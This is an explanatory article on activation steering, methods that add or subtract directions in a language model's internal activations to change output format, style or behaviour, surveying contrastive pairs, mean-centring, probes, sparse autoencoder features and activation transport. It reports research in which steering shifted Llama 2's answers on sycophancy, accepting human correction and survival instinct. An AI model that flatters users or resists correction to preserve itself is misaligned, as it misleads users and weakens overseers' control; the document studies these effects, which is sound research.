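# Positive and Negative Activation Anchoring: Steering a Language Model's Output Style and Format

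## What activation anchoring is and what it acts on

Activation anchoring changes the style or format of a language model's output by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or necessarily its prompt. An experimenter first records the activations on text that has some property, such as being in JSON (a machine-readable format of braces, field names and values), and on text that lacks it. During a later run, code shifts the activations toward the first pattern or away from it. The name "activation anchoring" has no standard definition, and researchers publish these methods as activation steering, steering vectors or activation engineering. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies something unrelated, the "anchoring effect", in which an arbitrary first number pulls later estimates toward it.

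A chat model normally answers the request "List some facts about Lionel Messi" in prose, but if "Format the output as JSON" is added, it answers with fields and values. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) used pairs like this to get JSON from prompts that never mention it. They ran the model on both versions of many requests, recorded its internal numbers at the end of each version, and averaged the differences. Because both versions in a pair share a topic, the topic's effect mostly cancels, leaving the effect of the instruction. They then asked the model to write a rubric for a software engineer's performance review, without specifying a format, and added the averaged difference to its internal numbers as it wrote. The model produced the rubric in JSON, with an id and nested entries for code quality,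 documentation and readability.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried this on Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter open model from Google. The edit reached 97.56% accuracy on the JSON test with no instruction in the prompt, but every output also began with the unwanted string "fastjson", the name of a software library.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

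A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In GPT-2-XL, the OpenAI model used in many of the early experiments, each list has 1,600 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens' lists into the current one, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each list separately. The layer adds its results to the list instead of overwriting it, so the list is a running sum of everything computed so far for that token. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

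After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model generates all its text this way, so changing the activations can change the text.

A change at a single layer affects every layer above it, because those layers work from the altered sum. Attention in those layers also carries the change to later tokens, including tokens whose own activations were not edited. If the change leads the model to produce a different next token, that token becomes part of the input for everything after it. For example, when the first token of an answer is an opening brace, the model has to continue the answer from that brace.

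In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) use a made-up model whose activations are single numbers to show how a change at one token spreads to others. The prompt is "I love dogs". At layer 6, "I" has the value 20 and "dogs" has the value 5. A separate run on the word "wedding" gives 36 at the same layer. Adding 36 to the value for "I" makes it 56 and leaves "dogs" at 5. At the final layer, however, the value for "dogs" is 15 instead of 12, because the layers in between let it draw on "I". Changes spread between tokens in the same way in real models.

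Activation anchoring requires reading a model's activations and writing them back in the middle of a run. This is easy with a model on one's own hardware but, as Turner and colleagues pointed out, generally impossible through a commercial API.

### The general edit

Nearly every method in this area is a variant of one line:

**new activation = old activation + strength × direction**

In symbols, h′ = h + α·v, where h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length as h, and the strength α is a single number that scales v. The experimenter chooses the layer, the tokens, v and α, and the model does the rest of its computation as usual.

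The direction comes from a reference pattern, which in the simplest case is the average activation on texts that share a property. Positive anchoring moves activations toward the pattern for a property the user wants, while negative anchoring moves them away from the pattern for one the user doesn't want. *GAPS* (2026), a paper on steering, likewise uses "target" examples to steer toward and "source" examples to steer away from. When v is the average activation on the target examples minus the average on the source examples, a single addition steers toward the target and away from the source, and flipping the sign of α reverses both effects.

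*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the sign flip. It applies a steering vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, to a conversation in which the user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the vector added at strength 2, the model answered that this was a great idea that would save on cooking and cleaning up. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar, calories and fat.

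The strength can be adjusted by degrees, unlike an instruction in the prompt, which is either there or not. Setting it too high causes oversteering, in which the text becomes repetitive, incoherent or wrong. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths below 15. When they set one vector about weddings to 100, GPT-2-XL wrote about a wedding, but its sentences no longer made sense.

The formula for steering "toward the reference pattern" can also overshoot that pattern. Constant steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token's activation, wherever it started. An activation that already looks like JSON gets the same push as one that looks like prose, and may go well past the reference. Stolfo and colleagues instead compute the strength separately for each token, so that the activation lands at the average position it has when the instruction is present.

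### Properties as directions

A vector recorded on requests about footballers can have a sensible effect on a rubric for engineers only if "answer in JSON" corresponds to roughly the same direction in both cases. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives, an activation is a sum of a few concept vectors, so the activation for "Paris" might contain "France", "capital cities" and "art" but not "baseball". The idea is older than chat models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare steering to arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

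Steering works, which is decent evidence for the hypothesis. Other researchers had shown that a simple linear classifier can often read a property off the activations, but this only establishes that the information is there. If adding a direction changes the output, then the model also uses that information, at least on the prompts tested.

Adding a vector affects the model differently from adding a word to the prompt, as Turner and colleagues found in two tests. First, they took a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", which made GPT-2-XL's completions abusive when added at layer 20, and replaced it with the difference between the two words' starting lists of numbers, before any layer had processed them. The completions were then barely angrier than normal, so most of the effect came from what the first twenty layers had computed, though this test relied on reading sample outputs. Second, they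 measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, with either a weddings vector added or the word "weddings" placed in front. On sentences about weddings, the vector cut perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value and the word cut it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left it almost unchanged, at 0.994, while the word raised it to 1.132.

The hypothesis holds only in part. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all features are. Steering for JSON only requires the JSON feature to be approximately a direction. But the paper also notes that real directions change across layers and languages, that their effect can level off, and that they are rarely at right angles to one another.

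The last of these matters most for changing the format and nothing else. If two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, in which three independent concepts have to fit into two dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, so moving along one changes the position along at least one other. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but researchers generally suppose that it represents far more concepts than that, so the directions can only be approximately at right angles. *How to track your tangent space* adds that concepts which tend to occur together can form curved structures, which a straight direction follows only for a short distance.

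Crowding also distorts the estimate of the direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that even when a property has a clean direction, averaging over a limited set of examples also picks up other features that happen to accompany it there. Xie's "fastjson" looks like a case of this, although Xie did not trace its source.

None of this explains why steering works. Bigelow and colleagues say the precise reason is unclear, and propose a model. They treat a language model as assigning odds to a concept, such as a particular persona, being present rather than absent. The logarithm of those odds is the sum of a starting term, for how likely the concept was to begin with, and an evidence term, for the evidence in the prompt. Examples in the prompt add to the evidence term, while steering shifts the starting term in proportion to the steering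 strength. Since probability follows an S-shaped curve in log odds, the same increase in strength can do almost nothing at one point and flip the behaviour at another. Fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the proposed model predicted held-out answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of yes-or-no persona questions. That is a very good fit, but yes-or-no answers are much simpler than a JSON document.

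### Where the methods came from

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding the right vector to a frozen model's activations could make it produce any given sentence. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train weights, until the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) generated that sentence. At layers 6 and 7 of 12, the output scored at least 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, even when they added the vector only at the first step. The score fell to 34 at the bottom of the stack and to 7 just before the output, where hardly any computation remains to make use of the change. They also averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews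 separately, then used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of new sentences. At strength 1.5, "The desserts were very bland" became "very tasty", and steering in the opposite direction turned "the taste is excellent!" into a loop about bitter taste. The method's main drawback was that every sentence needed its own round of optimisation.

Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, needs no optimisation, only two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". It runs the model on each, records the activations at one layer, subtracts the second set from the first, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued with "you are so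 beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The subtraction mattered. In another trial, when only a blank prompt was subtracted from "Love", the completion stayed as hostile as before.

Those examples are better evidence of what steering can do than of how often it works, because the team tried many prompt pairs and printed the most compelling of three completions for each. The measured results are less dramatic, except that a weddings vector applied at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding words from about 2% to over 90%. When the task was to continue a negative film review in a positive tone, Activation Addition raised LLaMA-3-8B's success rate from 0.417 to 0.669, but it also made the writing less fluent, raising the disfluency score from 6.1 to 15.2.

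Panickssery and colleagues thought that a single pair of prompts was too noisy a source. They complained that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours or hold up across prompts, and that its authors had tried it only on GPT-2-XL (the later version of that paper, with its OPT and LLaMA-3 results, answers the last point). Their own method, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses hundreds of pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question with two endings, the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at those two letters:

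v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

where N is the number of pairs and a(…) is the activation at the chosen layer. This is a difference in means, and because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, most of what is peculiar to the question drops out. The method then adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, where Activation Addition had changed only the beginning. Making one vector took less than five minutes on a single GPU.

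They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For answers that showed a survival instinct, the figures were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. The probability of sycophantic answers fell in both cases, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed at these strengths, but larger ones degraded the open-ended answers, so they kept the strength low. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024 with the first author's surname given as Rimsky, and much of the later literature cites it under that name.

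Later work keeps the addition used in both methods but changes almost everything around it. *GAPS*, for example, steers each number in an activation separately, and only if its current value looks more like the unwanted examples than the wanted ones. The plain version is now also available in ordinary software. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The steering vector, layers and strength are set in a configuration file, and each request can override them.

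## How the reference patterns are obtained

### Difference in means, step by step

Stolfo and colleagues took their requests from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in JSON" or "use no commas". Each IFEval prompt combines a request with its instructions, so they had GPT-4o remove the instructions and then add each format instruction to each bare request. After they dropped the combinations that also appear in the test set, about 450 examples per instruction remained. Each example gives a contrast pair, like the two Messi prompts described earlier, made up of the bare request and the same request with the instruction added.

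For one instruction and one layer, the computation goes like this:

1. Run the model on both versions of each request.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each input.
3. Subtract the activation without the instruction from the activation with it.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs.
5. Divide the result by its own length, so that only the direction is left.

In symbols, with x⁺ᵢ and xᵢ for the two activations of pair i:

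v = (1/N) × Σ (x⁺ᵢ − xᵢ), and u = v / ‖v‖

The reference pattern also comes from the same recordings. It is the average projection of the x⁺ activations onto u, a single number for how far the activations normally lie along the "JSON direction" when someone has asked for JSON.

In a chat model, the last input token usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers that software wraps around each message, and it opens the assistant's turn. At this token, the model can attend to the whole prompt and is about to choose the first word of its answer. Templates use different numbers of markers, so the best token to read can differ between models, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out.

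Subtracting within a pair removes most of the topic, but not all of it. A JSON answer about a footballer needs fields like "clubs" and "goals", while a JSON rubric for engineers needs quite different ones, so each difference contains a shift common to all JSON requests plus a remainder specific to that request. The remainders point in many directions and mostly cancel in the average, leaving the common shift. If they are independent, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so 450 pairs reduce it to about a twentieth of its size in a single pair. Stolfo and colleagues used only 20 pairs for instructions to include a particular word, and this was still enough to steer the model. They did not test how the quality of a vector depends on the number of pairs.

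Averaging can't remove anything that all the instructed prompts share, even if it is irrelevant. For example, every prompt in the JSON set is longer than its partner, and nearly all of them contain the word "JSON". The average also includes prompts whose instruction the model would have ignored. Stolfo and colleagues suggest filtering these out but did not, because this requires generating and checking an answer for every prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models toward personas for writing and grading short school answers, does filter, keeping a response only if a judge model scores it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

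### Reading a vector as words

A quick way to check whether a steering vector has captured what was intended is to multiply it by the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result shows which tokens the vector would promote if it went straight to the output.

The top tokens for the JSON vector at layer 18 of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, included "[{", "json" and "JSON". The bullet-list vector promoted bullet characters and asterisks, and the German vector promoted German words such as "die" and "im". The Urdu vector is a bit less reassuring because its top tokens were "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak", which relate more to where people speak Urdu than to writing in Urdu.

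The check also revealed a mistake. To keep a word out of the answer, Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions like "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". Many of these vectors promoted the banned word. The vector against "fish" had "fish", "Fish" and "marine" among its top tokens, so adding it would have made "fish" more likely. Presumably this is because a prompt that forbids fish still produces activations that are largely about fish. They switched to negative anchoring, in which they computed the vector for *including* the word and subtracted it. This avoided the word more reliably and did less damage to the text.

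Stolfo and colleagues also examined the individual differences before averaging, plotting them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which generally keeps similar points close together. The JSON, lowercase, no-comma and title instructions each formed a tight cluster, so requests on different topics had shifted in much the same way. But a tight cluster doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Steering for a title in double angle brackets helped at almost no layer in any of the four models, and sometimes the model printed only a run of "<<<".

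### Why an average loses the variable part

One instruction whose differences did not cluster was "End Checker", which tells the model to finish with a particular sentence. One prompt asks for "Is there anything else I can help you with?" and another for "Hope you agree with me". Averaging removes these sentences, as it does footballers and rubrics, because they vary from pair to pair. The average may keep something like "end with a set phrase", but it can't keep the specific phrase, which is what the test checks.

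The same goes for any instruction with an argument, a part the user fills in. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, count five such types among the twelve format instructions they took from IFEval: the number of sections, of bullet points, of highlighted passages and of words in capitals, and the closing phrase. They trained vectors to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. Leaving the five types out of the scoring raised the accuracy of their single-layer method by 6 to 10 points on all four models. The accuracy of prompting, which can easily include an argument, changed by less than 2 points on three models and fell by 5 on the fourth, so the remaining instructions were not simply easier for both methods.

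The workaround is to compute one vector per value of the argument. Stolfo and colleagues did this for word inclusion, computing each keyword's vector from 20 requests that need not relate to the keyword. This is quick enough to do on the fly for a single word. It is much less attractive for closing sentences, because each new sentence needs its own vector and a user could just type the sentence into the prompt.

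### Which text, and which tokens

Stolfo and colleagues read activations from prompts alone, Panickssery and colleagues read them at the answer letter, and *Persona Matters* averages them over all the tokens of a response. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) varied only where activations are read and found that this choice matters a great deal, though papers often treat it as a detail of the set-up.

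"Positive and Negative Activation Anchoring" used three open chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and 20 targets. Eleven were everyday things for the model to mention, such as cats or coffee, seven were styles, such as angry or emoji-heavy, and the other two were refusing to answer and talking nonsense. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. For the emoji target, a "prompt only" source is an instruction to answer in an emoji-heavy style, followed by a question. A "prompt and answer" source adds an answer full of emojis, and an "answer only" source is that answer by itself. From each source, the paper took either the activations at the last token or their average over all tokens.

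The steered models then answered general questions such as "What supports creativity?", 1,950 per model. An answer counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the target and was still readable, so "cat cat cat cat" failed. Ye and colleagues built vectors in up to five ways from each source, took the best result over the same grid of layers and strengths each time, and averaged:

| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
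|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | all | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | all | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | all | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The worst option on average is also the most obvious one. Someone who wants emojis might well collect texts full of emojis and average their activations, and this succeeded about a fifth of the time. The last token of a bare prompt, where no emoji has appeared yet, did more than twice as well. (Qwen is an exception at the top, with prompt and answer slightly ahead.)

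Ye and colleagues argue that the useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, such as writing an emoji. Activations from afterwards reflect that an emoji is already there, rather than that the model is about to write one. On this account, averaging over a prompt and its answer works fairly well because a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis.

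To separate the two, they used tasks that are finished once the answer is written, such as giving the opposite of "big". On 16 of these tasks, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already contained it. This is the most convincing part of the paper. They also removed the component along the "about to do it" direction from the vectors taken from prompts with answers, which cut Gemma's success rate from 0.521 to 0.305 and Qwen's from 0.527 to 0.334. This is weaker evidence, because the removed direction was itself a good steering vector for the same target, so removing it would probably lower the success rate whatever the explanation.

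If the moment just before the behaviour matters most, prompts that stop there should help. For the target "dog", one such prompt has an instruction to talk about dogs, three examples that do so, and an answer that breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". These prompts were the best source of reference patterns on all three models. When Ye and colleagues chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested on another, the prompts still beat the answer-only average by 0.25 on Llama, 0.32 on Gemma and 0.41 on Qwen.

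Even this activation contains a lot that has nothing to do with dogs, such as the chat format and the half-finished sentence about stress. Tail subtraction is meant to remove this content. It runs the final question and the broken-off answer again without the instruction and examples, then subtracts the resulting activation. Success on Gemma was 0.863 with the average of these differences, compared with 0.601 when subtracting neutral prompts with different endings and 0.288 when subtracting nothing. The order was the same on Llama (0.546, 0.348 and 0.168) and on Qwen.

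Tail subtraction is close to the earlier method of Stolfo and colleagues, which also holds the request fixed, removes only the instruction, and reads the last token before the answer. The new results are therefore decent evidence for the older method, though none of the 20 targets is JSON or anything like it; the nearest is emoji use. The scores in the table are also the best over a grid, so they overstate how well a single setting chosen in advance would do. The question of source text isn't entirely settled for personas, since Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in earlier work on a few persona traits.

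The kind of text used for extraction also matters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors for the same personas from descriptions, dialogue and narration. These vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. On Apertus-8B, an open model, the vector extracted from each kind of text steered that kind best. On narration, the narration vector had an average effect of 21.3, against 14.8 for the description vector and 5.3 for the dialogue vector, though the standard deviations across prompts were larger than the averages. For output formats, this suggests taking the source prompts from the kinds of requests the steered model will receive.

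### When there is no opposite: mean-centring

Contrast pairs need a version of each text without the property, which is easy to produce for "answer in JSON" but harder for "write like these 200 stories". *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that needs only examples of the property and a sample of ordinary text.

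They start from the fact that a model's activations are not spread evenly around zero. They all sit off to one side, so any activation can be written as

xᵢ = αᵢ·f + b + noiseᵢ

where f is the direction for the property, αᵢ is how strongly example i shows it, b is the offset common to everything the model reads, and the noise is whatever is peculiar to that example. Averaging over many examples removes the noise and leaves α·f + b. The offset b is large and carries no information about the property, so steering with this average mostly pushes the model in a direction that means nothing in particular. Averaging over ordinary text gives an estimate of b alone. Subtracting it leaves f, scaled by the average α.

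In the vocabulary check on GPT-2-XL, the plain averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all promoted the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph". In another test, Jorgensen and colleagues used vectors to make GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, perform six simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Mean-centring raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%, although it did not help at every layer.

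The derivation assumes that the noise averages to zero, which makes mean-centring weaker than contrast pairs. If all the fantasy stories are also short and in the past tense, f will include shortness and the past tense to the extent that ordinary text lacks them, whereas a matched pair would have cancelled both.

### The weights of a trained classifier

Another option is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell activations with the property from activations without it, and then use its weights as the steering vector. The probe multiplies an activation h by a list of weights w and turns the result into a probability σ(w·h). Training looks for the w that minimises

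−(1/K) × Σ [c·log σ(w·h) + (1 − c)·log(1 − σ(w·h))]

over K samples, where c is 1 for samples with the property and 0 for the others.

Difference in means gives the direction from the centre of one group of activations to the centre of the other, while a probe gives the direction that best separates the groups. These directions can be quite different. If the groups differ a little along one direction where activations hardly vary, and a lot along another where they vary widely, the probe may rely on the first. That is sensible for classifying, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be the best direction for steering.

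*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) compares difference in means with the probe on 150 properties, using 50 positive and 50 negative samples for each. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and showed the property. Difference in means had the higher success rate on Qwen3-1.7B (18.7% against 10.7%), while the probe was slightly ahead on Gemma-2-2B-it (23.2% against 22.2%) and Llama-3.2-3B (18.4% against 16.1%). The rates are low partly because many of the steering strengths tested were too weak or too strong. Surface properties such as uppercase, bold text and emojis were the hardest for both methods on all three models.

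Probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors on Qwen and Gemma. This may be partly because the two kinds of vector differ in length. With 100 samples in a space of thousands of dimensions, a probe can almost always separate the groups perfectly. After that, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the length of the probe vector w depends on when training stops. The length of a difference-in-means vector is the distance between the two groups' means. A strength that works for one kind of vector is therefore a poor guide for the other, unless both have been scaled to the same length.

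### Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature

The methods so far each produce one direction, and nothing in it explains what it contains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a ready-made dictionary of directions instead. It is a second network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e), and h ≈ W_d·z + b_d

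ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a feature, a direction that the SAE adds to its output when the matching entry of z is above zero. Any feature can serve as a steering vector. Public SAEs exist for several open models, and the website Neuronpedia provides short labels for their features written by a language model.

To choose among thousands of SAE features, Xie compares which ones are most active with and without the instruction. For each request, the procedure runs the model both ways, passes the last token's activation through the SAE, and records the K most active features. It then counts how often each feature makes the list in each condition, and keeps those that are common with the instruction but not without it. Picking the most active feature on JSON prompts alone wouldn't work, because some features are active on almost everything.

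For JSON on Gemma-2-9B-it, this step excluded features 1828 (labelled as references to API requests in code) and 717 (programming concepts and arrays). Steering with them brought no improvement, although both labels sound relevant. The comparison kept features 5340, 720 and 7211, which all have labels about JSON. Despite their similar labels, accuracy on the JSON test was 43.9% with 5340, 25.6% with 720 and 0% with 7211, all far below the difference in means.

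Lowercase gave the opposite result. With K = 5, the comparison left features 5821 and 16364, whose labels concern things like audio and punctuation, yet each produced lowercase text more than 90% of the time. A relevant label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to steer well, and Xie recommends treating the labels as a supplementary reference only. The labels describe the text on which a feature is active, but steering depends on the feature's effect on the output, which has to be tested. Ye and colleagues include such a test in their own SAE method. They collect the features that are active across all the source examples, try each one as a steering vector, and keep the best.

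### Fixing the direction during training

All of these methods look for a direction that the model happened to learn during training. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose the direction first and train the model to use it. Despite the similar name, their technique differs from activation anchoring because it shapes the model's weights. It does, however, make the same kind of edit possible later.

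The method adds terms to the training loss, the score that training tries to reduce. The network first scales every activation to length 1. For an example labelled with the concept, the anchor term is

1 − z·v

where z is the scaled activation and v is the chosen direction. It is zero when the two line up and grows as they diverge, so training pulls labelled examples toward v. A separation term applies to all examples and discourages them from bunching together. An optional repulsion term, max(0, z·v), pushes everything away from v, so that only the labelled concept has a strong reason to be there.

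Fraser and Wielopolski tested this on very small autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. They assigned "red" to the first number and labelled only about 83 of 96,064 training examples, under 0.1%. The intended arrangement appeared in all 60 training runs. In the model they examined most closely, they removed the red direction from the activations as the network ran. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, about what a plain grey output would give. Lime, cyan and purple were unaffected.

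Permanently deleting the weights for that first number was less selective. It destroyed red but also cyan, which had come to depend on the same number. With the repulsion term added, deletion removed only red.

With this method, nobody would need to find the direction in a language model or wonder what else it contains. But a colour is much simpler than an output format, and a chat model has thousands of dimensions rather than four or five. The method also requires control over training, and someone must decide before training starts which properties people will later want to steer.

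## How activations are moved toward or away from a reference

Once an experimenter has a direction and a reference pattern, several formulas can turn them into an edit, and they can move the same activation to quite different places. In a made-up example with two numbers per activation, the steering direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation is h = (2, 1). The projection of h onto u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. When a prompt asks for JSON, activations project to 5 on average, so 5 is the reference mean.

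### Sliding along the direction

Constant steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to every token's activation:

h′ = h + α·u

With α = 3, the activation (2, 1) moves to (3.8, 3.4), which projects to 5, the reference mean. It reaches the mean only because its original projection was 2. The activation (5, 2.5) already projects to 5, and the same push moves it to (6.8, 4.9), which projects to 8.

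Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by computing the strength from the distance left to cover. If m is the reference mean, then

α = m − h·u, so h′ = h + (m − h·u)·u

This again moves (2, 1) by 3u, but (5, 2.5) does not move. An activation that is too far along u, such as (8, 4) with a projection of 8, gets a strength of −3 and moves back to (6.2, 1.6), which never happens with constant steering. The strength now varies by token, which the next section discusses.

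A drawback is that the rule sets every token's projection to exactly 5. Activations on real JSON prompts vary around their mean, and the rule removes that variation, including any that was useful. The reference mean comes from the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, but the edit applies to every token. There is no particular reason to expect 5 to be the normal value for a token halfway through a long text field.

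For negative anchoring, the simplest edit is subtraction, h′ = h − α·u. Subtracting 3u from (2, 1) gives (0.2, −1.4), which projects to −1. Another option is to remove the projection altogether:

h′ = h − (h·u)·u

This takes (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto u is 0. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, calls this orthogonalisation because the result is at right angles to u. The operation needs no strength setting, can't overshoot zero, and changes nothing further if repeated.

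A projection of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the property is absent. As the derivation of mean-centring assumed, activations tend to be centred away from zero, so ordinary prose might have an average projection of 1. Removing the projection would then move the activation past ordinary prose. If the projection starts at −2, removing it moves the activation toward the property. Using Stolfo and colleagues' rule with the average for prose as the reference would avoid overshooting ordinary prose. If that average is 1, (2, 1) would move to (1.4, 0.2). But an activation with a projection of −2 would now move up to 1, so the edit would also have to skip activations that are already below the reference.

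The edits are easiest to compare by what they do to the projection p:

| Edit | New projection | From 2 | From 5 | From 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3u | p + 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Move to the reference mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Subtract 3u | p − 3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Remove the projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four edits change the activation only along u. The part of (2, 1) at right angles to u is (0.8, −0.6), and it stays the same after every edit in the table.

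### Activation Transport: mapping one distribution onto another

Each new projection in the table has the form ωp + β. Adding and subtracting have a slope ω of 1, which keeps all the variation between tokens, while the other two edits have a slope of 0, which keeps none. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the slope from data. Its method, Activation Transport, borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

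Activation Transport has no single steering vector. It treats each of the numbers in an activation separately. To make a model less toxic, it runs the model on a few hundred toxic sentences and a few hundred non-toxic ones, and averages each number over the tokens of each sentence. This gives a list of source values a and a list of target values b for every number. It sorts both lists, matches the smallest with the smallest and so on up, and fits a straight line T(a) = ωa + β by minimising

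Σ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)²

where the subscript (i) means the i-th smallest value.

Suppose the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 4, 6 and 8. The means are 2 and 6, so a constant shift adds 4 and gives 5, 6 and 7. The mean is now right, but the lowest value is too high and the highest is too low. The fitted line maps each source value a to 2a + 2, which gives 4, 6 and 8. Because the method matches values by rank, the toxic sentences don't need non-toxic counterparts.

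*One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out that shifting by the difference in means is the optimal map between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with equal covariances, that is, the same spread and orientation. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences on Gemma-2-2B and found that they differ, so they argue for fitting a slope. *One Vector or Many?* also examines CHaRS, a method that goes further by sorting each set of activations into clusters and transporting between the clusters. This would help if a property took several distinct forms.

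The strength λ in Activation Transport blends the old value with the new one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)·a + λ·(ωa + β)

The parameter λ sets how far each activation moves, from no change at λ = 0 to the full mapped value at λ = 1. When suppressing something, the method edits only values within the range of the source examples, because a line fitted to a few hundred points is least reliable outside that range. It fits the layers in order, with the earlier edits switched on, because an edit at one layer changes the next layer's input. Each map is linear, so it can be merged into the model's weights and then adds no computation at run time.

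Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. A simpler version, which fixes the slope at 1 and so only shifts each number in the activation by a difference in means, lowered the toxic share to 0.54% and 1.38%. The fitted slope, the method's new idea, therefore made no real difference to toxicity.

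Fitting the slope gave similar results at the best strength but made that strength easier to choose without a search. In a test that made Gemma-2-2B write about seven chosen concepts, the fitted maps worked best at about λ = 1, where a judge model gave a median probability of 0.87 that the concept was present. The fixed-slope version needed about 2.5. A third method, which steers along the weights of a classifier, did about as well as the fitted maps but needed a strength of about 5, and had needed 8 for toxicity on the same model.

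Later work has kept the basic construction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) builds on both Activation Transport and a newer method, LinEAS, which also fits one line per number at chosen points in each layer. No such method can steer a property that shows up only in how two numbers vary together. Each number then has the same distribution with and without the property, so every fitted line is T(a) = a and the edit changes nothing.

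### Changing the angle, the length or both

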